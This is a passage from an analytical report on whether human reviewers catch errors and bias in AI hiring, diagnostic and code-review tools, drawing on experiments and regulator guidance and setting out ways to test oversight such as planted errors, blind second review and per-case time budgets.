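For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and 528 gave usable data. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so an attentive participant had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

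Participants first chose without advice. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate level matched the bias that the researchers had measured in three real language models. These are the results for the eight well-paid occupations:

| Advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
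| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups about equally without biased advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. They resisted the advice only when it was totally biased, and their choices then differed from the tool's by about ten percentage points. Previous hiring experience made no difference in an exploratory analysis. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them.

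Participants in the experiment had little reason to reject a recommendation. The four candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was a natural tie-breaker, and participants earned a flat fee however well they chose. The results therefore don't show how often a recruiter would pick a clearly weaker applicant because a tool recommended them. They do fit the common situation where a recruiter has many similar applications, which is also where discrimination is hardest to notice.

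Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people closer to real reviewers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Members of the public had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep money they had received. Acting as employers or lenders, the professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, and their own pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

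One group of professionals decided alone, and a second had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory generic model as readily as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when the model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, but they showed no gender gap with the fair model and discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

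These professionals disagreed with the model nearly half the time, yet it still reversed the direction of their bias. A personnel department therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with its ranking tool as proof that recruiters think for themselves. The researchers' warning about discrimination did not prevent the reversal. Although the warning did not address automation bias, the result is discouraging for any provider that hopes to meet Article 14's awareness duty with a line of text on the screen.

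Several differences between the experiments could explain why the American participants copied the tool and the European professionals largely ignored it. The professionals had money at stake, and their applicants differed in more than race. They had also stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

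### Doctors checking a language model

Medical experiments can show more directly than hiring experiments whether a reviewer catches an error, because medical cases usually have a right answer, while people can disagree about who the best candidate is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

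Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The true effect of a wrong recommendation is probably larger than these averages, because three of the six cases came with good advice and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

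After 20 hours of training, far more than most recruiters are likely to get, doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to errors they were qualified to spot. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a correct decision tenfold, presumably measured as odds. Incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. Anyone judging a review process by its average results could miss this, since a tool that is usually right will raise the average even when reviewers accept its errors.

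### Review in ordinary work

Experiments last an hour or two, and participants know they are being studied. Two sources from 2026 describe what happens to review in organisations that use AI every day.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making decisions alone. Managers concentrated on candidates with high scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

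In the regulator's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but prioritises the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The rejected candidates therefore get only a nominal review, unlike the successful ones. The regulator examined whether managers reviewed candidates properly, but did not measure how many of the red candidates deserved a better rating.

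The most detailed record of how people review a rising volume of work comes from software. Programmers propose changes to a shared codebase by submitting pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI.

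Output per developer doubled, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all changes. The share of changes with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

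The median reviewer completed about three reviews with comments a month throughout, and almost all the extra work consisted of approvals without comment. If a personnel department doubled the number of files per recruiter, each recruiter might likewise think carefully about only as many applicants as before and click through the rest.

Even so, there was no sharp drop in measured quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had rarely caught problems. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study by He and colleagues rules out only a sudden drop in quality. The company they chose is also an extreme case, with unlimited AI budgets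 and enthusiastic management.

### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Anchoring on the output

The Dutch guidance warned that reviewers anchor their judgement on whatever they see first. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measures this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good cases from bad ones from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. The second quantity is the threshold, *c*:

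*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of good cases that a person accepts, *F* is the share of bad cases they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A positive *c* means the person is cautious.

Suppose a recruiter working alone invites 60 of 100 suitable applicants and 20 of 100 unsuitable ones. With a tool's recommendations, the same recruiter invites 80 suitable applicants and 40 unsuitable ones. In both cases, 140 of the 200 decisions are right, and the recruiter is equally good at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. But *c* has fallen from about +0.29 to −0.29, a change that an employer tracking only accuracy would miss.

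In the experiment, people had a cautious threshold for saying yes when they saw no recommendations, and recommendations lowered it. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their thresholds moved as much as novices' did. This is a problem for oversight because a reviewer is supposed to apply an independent standard, and seeing the advice changes that standard.

#### Workload

Reviewers who have too many cases have too little time for each. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

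It is harder to prove that workload alone makes review worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers also introduced AI reviewers and later automatic approval while the workload was rising, so some of the decline in human review was deliberate rather than a result of fatigue. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they attracted about 9% more comments. Reviewers paid less attention to all changes, not just those written by AI.

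Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

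#### Rare errors

People tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

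Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to build that trust, although the experiment had no group that saw errors from the start. Real tools can give many more correct suggestions before making an error. If a ranking tool seriously misplaces one applicant in 200 and a recruiter reads 40 files a day, the recruiter will see about one such error a week, with nothing to flag it.

Few experiments test AI tools with low error rates, because researchers need enough errors to measure. Errors affected half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the radiologists' later cases. Participants therefore had many more chances to become suspicious than a recruiter with a good tool would. But users of a tool that seldom fails also have fewer errors to miss, so the total harm may still be small.

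#### Loss of skill

Reviewers may lose the ability to do the work unaided, and with it the ability to recognise bad advice. Green mentions 1983 research on how automation lets human skills deteriorate. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a system improves results now while weakening its users' ability to work without it.

This explanation is the least well supported, because testing it takes months or years and most experiments last no more than an afternoon. There is some evidence for a related effect. The same paper cites experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI system's biases after its advice had stopped. A recruiter who had learned from a tool to distrust career breaks would be a poor check on that tool, even if their skills had not declined.

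#### Lack of independent information

A reviewer who has only the same information as the tool has little basis for correcting it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the models and the professionals the same applicant data. The professionals said in interviews that their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, which the experiment gave them almost no chance to do. They might have corrected the model more successfully if they had met the applicants.

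According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Many reviewers also never learn how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. Recruiters can never get this feedback on rejected applicants, because nobody finds out how well those people would have done.

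#### Penalties for disagreeing

Disagreeing with AI advice can mean extra work for a reviewer or displease their employer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. People corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which seems to concern the same experiment, adds that the number of errors on the first few screens did not affect people's performance. This is some evidence against the idea that a tool's early accuracy affects how carefully people check its output.

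There is less evidence on pressure from employers. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their view of fairness, they put the company first. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but the finding is consistent with what happened in the Polish employment offices, where staff who knew that the system logged every correction rarely made one.

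### When review helps

Human review works well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn consultations into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check their own notes were at the consultation, so they can compare each sentence with their memory, an advantage most recruiters lack. They are worse at catching omissions, because nothing on the page shows that a symptom is missing. Recruiters reviewing a shortlist have the same problem, because the worst errors are the people wrongly left off it.

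In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. A recruiter who spent that long on each of 400 applications would need 30 hours.

Doctors do not always adopt what a model tells them, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists were not copying the chatbot, but it does not show that they were catching its mistakes, because doctors who ignored the chatbot completely would have produced the same result.

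#### Rejecting good advice

People can also do worse by ignoring AI advice. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned more by following either model every time, including the discriminatory one. They followed the models so loosely that they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. The doctors who had the model may have written worse prompts than the researchers did, but they probably also discounted some good answers.

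*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of them was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

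That comparison is demanding, because a recruiter using a ranking tool could do worse than the tool alone and still do better than a recruiter without one. But the result is awkward for Article 14, because as tools improve, human reviewers become more likely to make decisions worse on average, even if they remain the only safeguard against the tools' remaining errors.

#### Explanations, training and warnings

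Explanations do not always help people review AI advice. A fluent explanation can make the advice more convincing without making it easier to check. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a researchers' opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

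Training seems to help people use good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors gained more from language models after AI-literacy training. The Pakistani doctors had such training and still followed planted errors. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs. Their choices then departed from racial stereotypes up to 13% more, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

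The most promising result comes from warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, calculated from the judgements of three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

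The traffic light showed doctors where errors were likely, which a standing reminder to be careful cannot do. But some doctors may have shifted their trust from the model to the light, which would leave them unprotected whenever all the models made the same mistake.

### From experiments to trained staff

Expertise helps people reviewing AI advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many cases right as the inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. An employer therefore cannot rely on a recruiter's seniority alone.

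Having a stake in the result could make human review better or worse. A recruiter who has to work with the person they hire has more reason to read carefully than someone earning $8.65 for an online task. But the recruiter is barely affected by wrongly rejecting a good applicant, the error that matters most for discrimination. The Joint Research Centre paid the professionals in its study for picking good performers, and they still discriminated.

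Laboratory studies also leave out conditions that make review easier, such as being able to consult colleagues, phone the applicant or return to a file the next day. They also omit boredom, a queue and a manager who wants the vacancy filled, all of which make review harder. The regulator's findings and the software company's logs suggest that these pressures often outweigh the advantages when volumes are high. However, both sources measure effort and provide little evidence about errors.

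The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Very experienced radiologists missed 54% of an AI system's errors in a simulation, but that doesn't mean a particular hospital's radiologists will miss the same share. An organisation that lists human review as a safeguard without testing it is in effect assuming that reviewers will miss no errors, which is a bigger mistake than relying on the 54% figure.

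### Blame and accountability

Even if reviewers often miss errors, organisations may keep them because they can take the blame. Green argues that oversight policies shift accountability from the leaders who choose an algorithm and design the process around it to frontline staff who have little power over either. When something goes wrong, the agency can point out that a person made the final decision. Critics call such a role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash. Wilson, Swana and colleagues likewise warn that talk of a "human in the loop" can help organisations avoid accountability.

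The software company illustrates how this could happen, although He and colleagues report no such case. Its chief technology officer set the target, and managers decided how many reviewers to have. But if a harmful change had gone through with a silent approval, the reviewer's name would have been on the record.

Defenders of human review can argue that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Wilson, Sim and colleagues include accountability and reasoning that others can challenge among the reasons for keeping people involved. *Better together*, an article on fairness and oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness in their own right. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons, explain a career break and expect a reply from someone who can reconsider. This has value even if the recruiter makes as many mistakes as the tool. Green partly agrees, accepting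 that justice in individual cases needs human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context.

Accountability may also improve accuracy, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to understand it first. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

Accountability is a good reason to keep human reviewers when they have the time and authority to properly explain their decisions. This reasoning does not apply to a manager who glances at candidates the tool has marked red before rejecting them, because that manager could tell an applicant nothing except the colour. Nor does it apply to a reviewer who is held responsible for errors caused by a workload that others set. For accountability to be more than blame, it has to extend to the people who control the conditions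 of review, which in most companies means the managers who decide how many files each recruiter gets. An employer that keeps a recruiter in the process mainly so that someone is answerable to applicants still needs another way to catch the tool's mistakes.

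## How to test whether review works

An employer that relies on recruiters to catch its ranking tool's mistakes can measure how many they catch. It has to compare the decisions after review with those the tool would have produced alone, using cases where someone can establish the right answer. Published research can't replace this test because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it discusses concepts or uses artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work.

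### From checklists to experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to range from simple checklists to full experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14's requirements into items that an auditor can tick off, for example that the overseer knows people tend to overtrust AI, has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and has a stop button. An employer could satisfy all three with a morning's training and a software update, even if no recruiter ever corrected a score. A checklist can also grow without limit, because an auditor could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, each in any amount of detail.

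In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Experiments give direct evidence, but they require people with training in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and a system update or a change of staff can make them outdated.

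Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. That saves money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for the employer whose training lasted a morning. The severity of the possible harm is a better reason to experiment than an unclear result. An employer that counts human review among its safeguards against discrimination should test it with an experiment even if the checklist is complete.

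Without concrete standards, they warn, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if auditors accept after-the-fact justifications. An organisation can reduce this problem by setting the pass mark before the test. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for technical and compliance staff, calls for a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

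### The Dagstuhl framework

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, led to a more detailed account of what to test for, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. Recruiters who can process applications when the ranking tool is down can manage a handover, but they may still not notice a bad ranking.

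The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. Its hiring example is a tool that transcribes recorded video interviews and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager gets a warning about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the score. In the systemic layer, a technician watches how scores shift between groups. In the compliance layer, an officer decides whether the problems the others report are fairness issues. Both the technician and the officer can stop the tool.

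Gaube and colleagues also set out five preconditions that help explain why a review failed. Suppose the manager rejects several good applicants because of garbled transcripts. The warning may not have been on the screen, or the manager may not have noticed it or understood what it meant for the score. The manager may also have understood it but lacked the authority to ignore the score or the time to watch the video. These failures need different remedies, and more training would fix only some of them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes replacing claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently.

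The framework includes a template for documenting these arrangements. When the researchers filled it in for hiring, they found that it could become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. They leave open how to measure whether oversight is effective, so an organisation still needs a way to count errors.

### Counting errors before and after review

For yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to invite an applicant to interview, three rates are enough:

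- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by overriding them

Among *N* cases, the system makes *Ne* errors. The reviewer leaves *Ne*(1 − *d*) of them in place and adds *N*(1 − *e*)*f* new ones. The number of errors after review is therefore:

*N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

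Without review, there would be *Ne* errors, so review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through all 2,000 and override 100. One is careful, and the other overrides at random.

| | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 80 | 20 | 40 |
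| Random reviewer | 5 | 95 | 190 |

The careful reviewer has a *d* of 80% and an *f* of about 1%, and removes more than half of the errors. The random reviewer has a rate of 5% for both, and nearly doubles the errors. Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, so an employer that tracked only the override rate would think them equally good.

Real audits have the same problem. An external audit cited in EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) found that in 95% of cases, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Both reviewers in the example had the same agreement rate. A high correction rate doesn't prove that review works either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

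With a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so to reduce errors overall a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. If one output in 200 is wrong, the figure rises to 199. This is one reason human reviewers can make a good tool worse. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), notes that people sometimes accept a system's suggestions blindly and sometimes reject them on principle. Blind acceptance leaves every error in place, while rejection on principle corrects some errors but can add many more.

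In the condition, *ed* is the share of all cases that the reviewer overrides correctly, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share they override wrongly. Review therefore reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An employer can check this without knowing the tool's error rate.

The formula gives all errors the same weight, but they are rarely equally bad. Inviting an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour, while rejecting a suitable one may deprive that person of a job. An employer should therefore calculate the rates separately for the tool's invitations and its rejections, and for different groups of applicants. A recruiter who reversed dozens of wrongful rejections of men but none of women would have a good overall result despite making discrimination worse.

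### Planted errors

An organisation can measure *d* by putting outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this with software that adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real bags, because real threats are too rare to keep screeners alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require this, and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. The images appear at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one.

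A small test can show that review is only nominal. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of errors has a (1 − *d*)²⁰ chance of missing 20 in a row, which is 5% when *d* is about 14%. So if a recruiter catches none of 20 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the recruiter's true detection rate is no higher than about 14%. But 20 errors are too few to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one, because a recruiter who catches 16 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

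Planted errors measure only *d*, and a recruiter who overrides everything will catch them all, so the test also needs outputs that the employer knows to be correct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but the study did not measure false alarms. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who caught 71% of errors would still add more errors than they removed if they wrongly changed more than about 3.7% of its correct outputs.

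The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may miss different things than AI reviewers do, but a test for recruiters should still include good applicants the tool left out, as well as poor ones it selected.

#### Making the test realistic

A planted error can be too easy to spot. Some of the airport images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios, which could make them less useful. In recruitment, a very low score for an outstanding applicant may be just as obvious. The tool's own past mistakes are a better source of test errors, and the employer can collect them from complaints and audits.

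Planting mistakes too often also distorts the result. If a recruiter sees about one real mistake a week, adding 20 planted ones over four weeks makes mistakes six times as common, and the recruiter will probably become more suspicious. If the employer spreads them over 20 weeks, the weekly number of mistakes only doubles, but the test takes nearly five months.

#### Protecting real people

If an employer tests a recruiter by giving a real applicant a false low score, and the recruiter accepts it, the applicant loses an interview because of the test. The EDPS accepts regularly planted anomalies only if they do not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance, and the Spanish guide to Article 14 excludes deliberate errors from live use.

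An employer can avoid most of the harm by testing recruiters with invented applicants instead of altering real people's scores. The software must remove the invented applicants before the shortlist takes effect and give any places they took to real applicants. Replaying closed cases cannot affect anybody's application, but recruiters may realise that they are being tested. A sensible approach would be to measure *d* and *f* on closed cases, then use a few invented applicants in live work to check whether recruiters do as well when they don't know they are being tested.

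Employers should tell staff that such tests take place, but not when. They should also be careful about punishing poor results, because a recruiter who fears missing a planted error has an incentive to override anything doubtful, which raises *f* and may leave more errors than before.

### Blind second review

An organisation can also have a second person judge real cases. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, where the second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision, from a parallel one, where both judge independently. Only the parallel check is suitable for measuring review. The second reviewer should see neither the first one's decision nor the tool's output.

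The easiest way to start is to have a second reviewer check a sample of overrides. In the example above, about eight of ten overrides by the careful reviewer would turn out to be right, compared with probably none or one of ten by the random reviewer. But this check cannot find the errors that a reviewer accepted, and it is impossible if the reviewer never overrides anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of agreements too. A 10% sample of the careful reviewer's 1,900 agreements would contain about two missed errors, compared with nine or ten for the random reviewer.

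Those numbers are small enough for the second reviewer's own mistakes to matter. Someone who misjudges 5% of cases would report nine or ten errors in a sample that had none. An employer should therefore have a third person or a panel re-examine and settle each disagreement. The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for this and a record of how often reviewers agree. If two experienced recruiters disagree about 15% of applicants without any tool, the employer should not assume that every time a reviewer departs from the tool's advice, it is either a correction or a mistake.

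The EDPS checklist also suggests testing reviewers periodically without the system. An employer could then compare the tool alone, recruiters alone and recruiters with the tool on a set of cases with known answers. This is the only one of these tests that can show synergy, meaning that recruiters with the tool do better than either alone. It may instead show that the tool or the recruiters would do better alone.

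### Time per case

An employer can work out a time budget for review before it buys the tool, without knowing the right answer to any case. A recruiter with 400 cases and seven hours has 63 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes three minutes, seven hours is enough for 140 files, and the recruiter has to skim or skip the other 260.

The time budget should also cover overrides. Suppose a recruiter ought to override 5% of recommendations, and each override takes another ten minutes for a phone call and a written reason. The average then rises to three and a half minutes per file, and the daily limit falls to 120. If the employer doesn't allow for this extra time, recruiters who override will fall behind those who do not.

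Spending too little time on review is strong evidence that the review is nominal, but a reviewer can spend enough time and still review poorly. Software logs can also overstate review time, because a file can stay open while the recruiter is at lunch. They are most useful for finding files that a recruiter opened for only a few seconds or never opened.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops studied how people experienced the work and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

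Even when reviewers have enough time on paper, targets can leave them too little in practice. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

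### Design measures and their evidence

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the measures that improve review as "known". They include having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's output, showing a range instead of a single figure, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and managing workload. All are reasonable, but the evidence for them is weaker than "known" suggests, so an organisation should test any it adopts.

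#### Judging before seeing the output

If a recruiter records a view of the applicant before the score appears, the score cannot shape that first judgement. The EDPS says showing a system's output later can reduce automation bias, and cites radiology, where some clinicians make an initial assessment before they see the system's assessment. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, biased advice still changed whom participants favoured, even though they had stated their preferences first.

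The measure is valuable in any case because it lets the employer see how often the score changed a recruiter's mind and, where the employer can establish the right answer, whether the change was for the better. But the recruiter has to read every file without help, which loses much of the time the employer bought the tool to save. The measure therefore suits decisions with few cases and high stakes better than a first sift of 400 applications.

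#### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful outputs, as the traffic lights did for doctors who checked a language model's advice. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the effects of both confidence scores and training as inconsistent. A confidence score also helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. If a tool misreads a CV but reports 95% confidence, the recruiter is less likely to check that CV.

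The same paper reports that for some tasks, people and systems together are more accurate when the system proposes a set of answers and the person must choose from it. Restricting the person's choice in this way would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard the output altogether.

Adding detail can make review worse in two ways. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, argues that longer records of how a system reached its answer make overseers more willing to reject the answer, even when it is correct. Explanations can therefore lower *d* or raise *f*, and a test that measures only one of them could miss the harm.

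#### Sampling

An organisation that cannot review everything properly can review a random sample, but this is a weak way to correct individual errors. If the careful reviewer in the example read only a quarter of the 2,000 cases, they would correct about 20 errors and wrongly change about five correct outputs, leaving 85 errors.

Sampling is much more useful for finding patterns, because an employer that finds a fault and has it fixed lowers *e* for every later applicant. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with cases sampled at higher rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The employer then has to adjust for the uneven sampling rates when it estimates errors overall.

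#### Routing hard cases

Routing sends a person only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a filter picks out 400 of the 2,000 cases, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The careful reviewer, working at the same rates, would correct 56 errors and spoil three or four correct outputs. About 47 errors would remain, compared with 40 after a full review, but the reviewer would check only a fifth as many cases. To reduce errors overall, the reviewer would now need to be only about five times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

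How well this works depends on the filter. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases. Each system answered a question about a patient's record and stated its confidence, and a rule then decided which answers a clinician would review. The researchers chose the rule that required the least review while meeting a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on different cases. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at signalling which answers were doubtful.

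The method assumes a level of clinician performance, so its percentages apply to a real hospital only if the clinicians there perform that well. An organisation can use Chatrath and colleagues' method to choose how much to review, but it still has to measure *d* and *f* itself.

Routing also leaves some errors, 30 in the example, that no reviewer will see. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will detect unusual cases and route them to a reviewer. If the decisions significantly affect people, the 1,600 that bypass the reviewer count as solely automated under data protection law, however well the filter works.

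### When nobody knows the right answer

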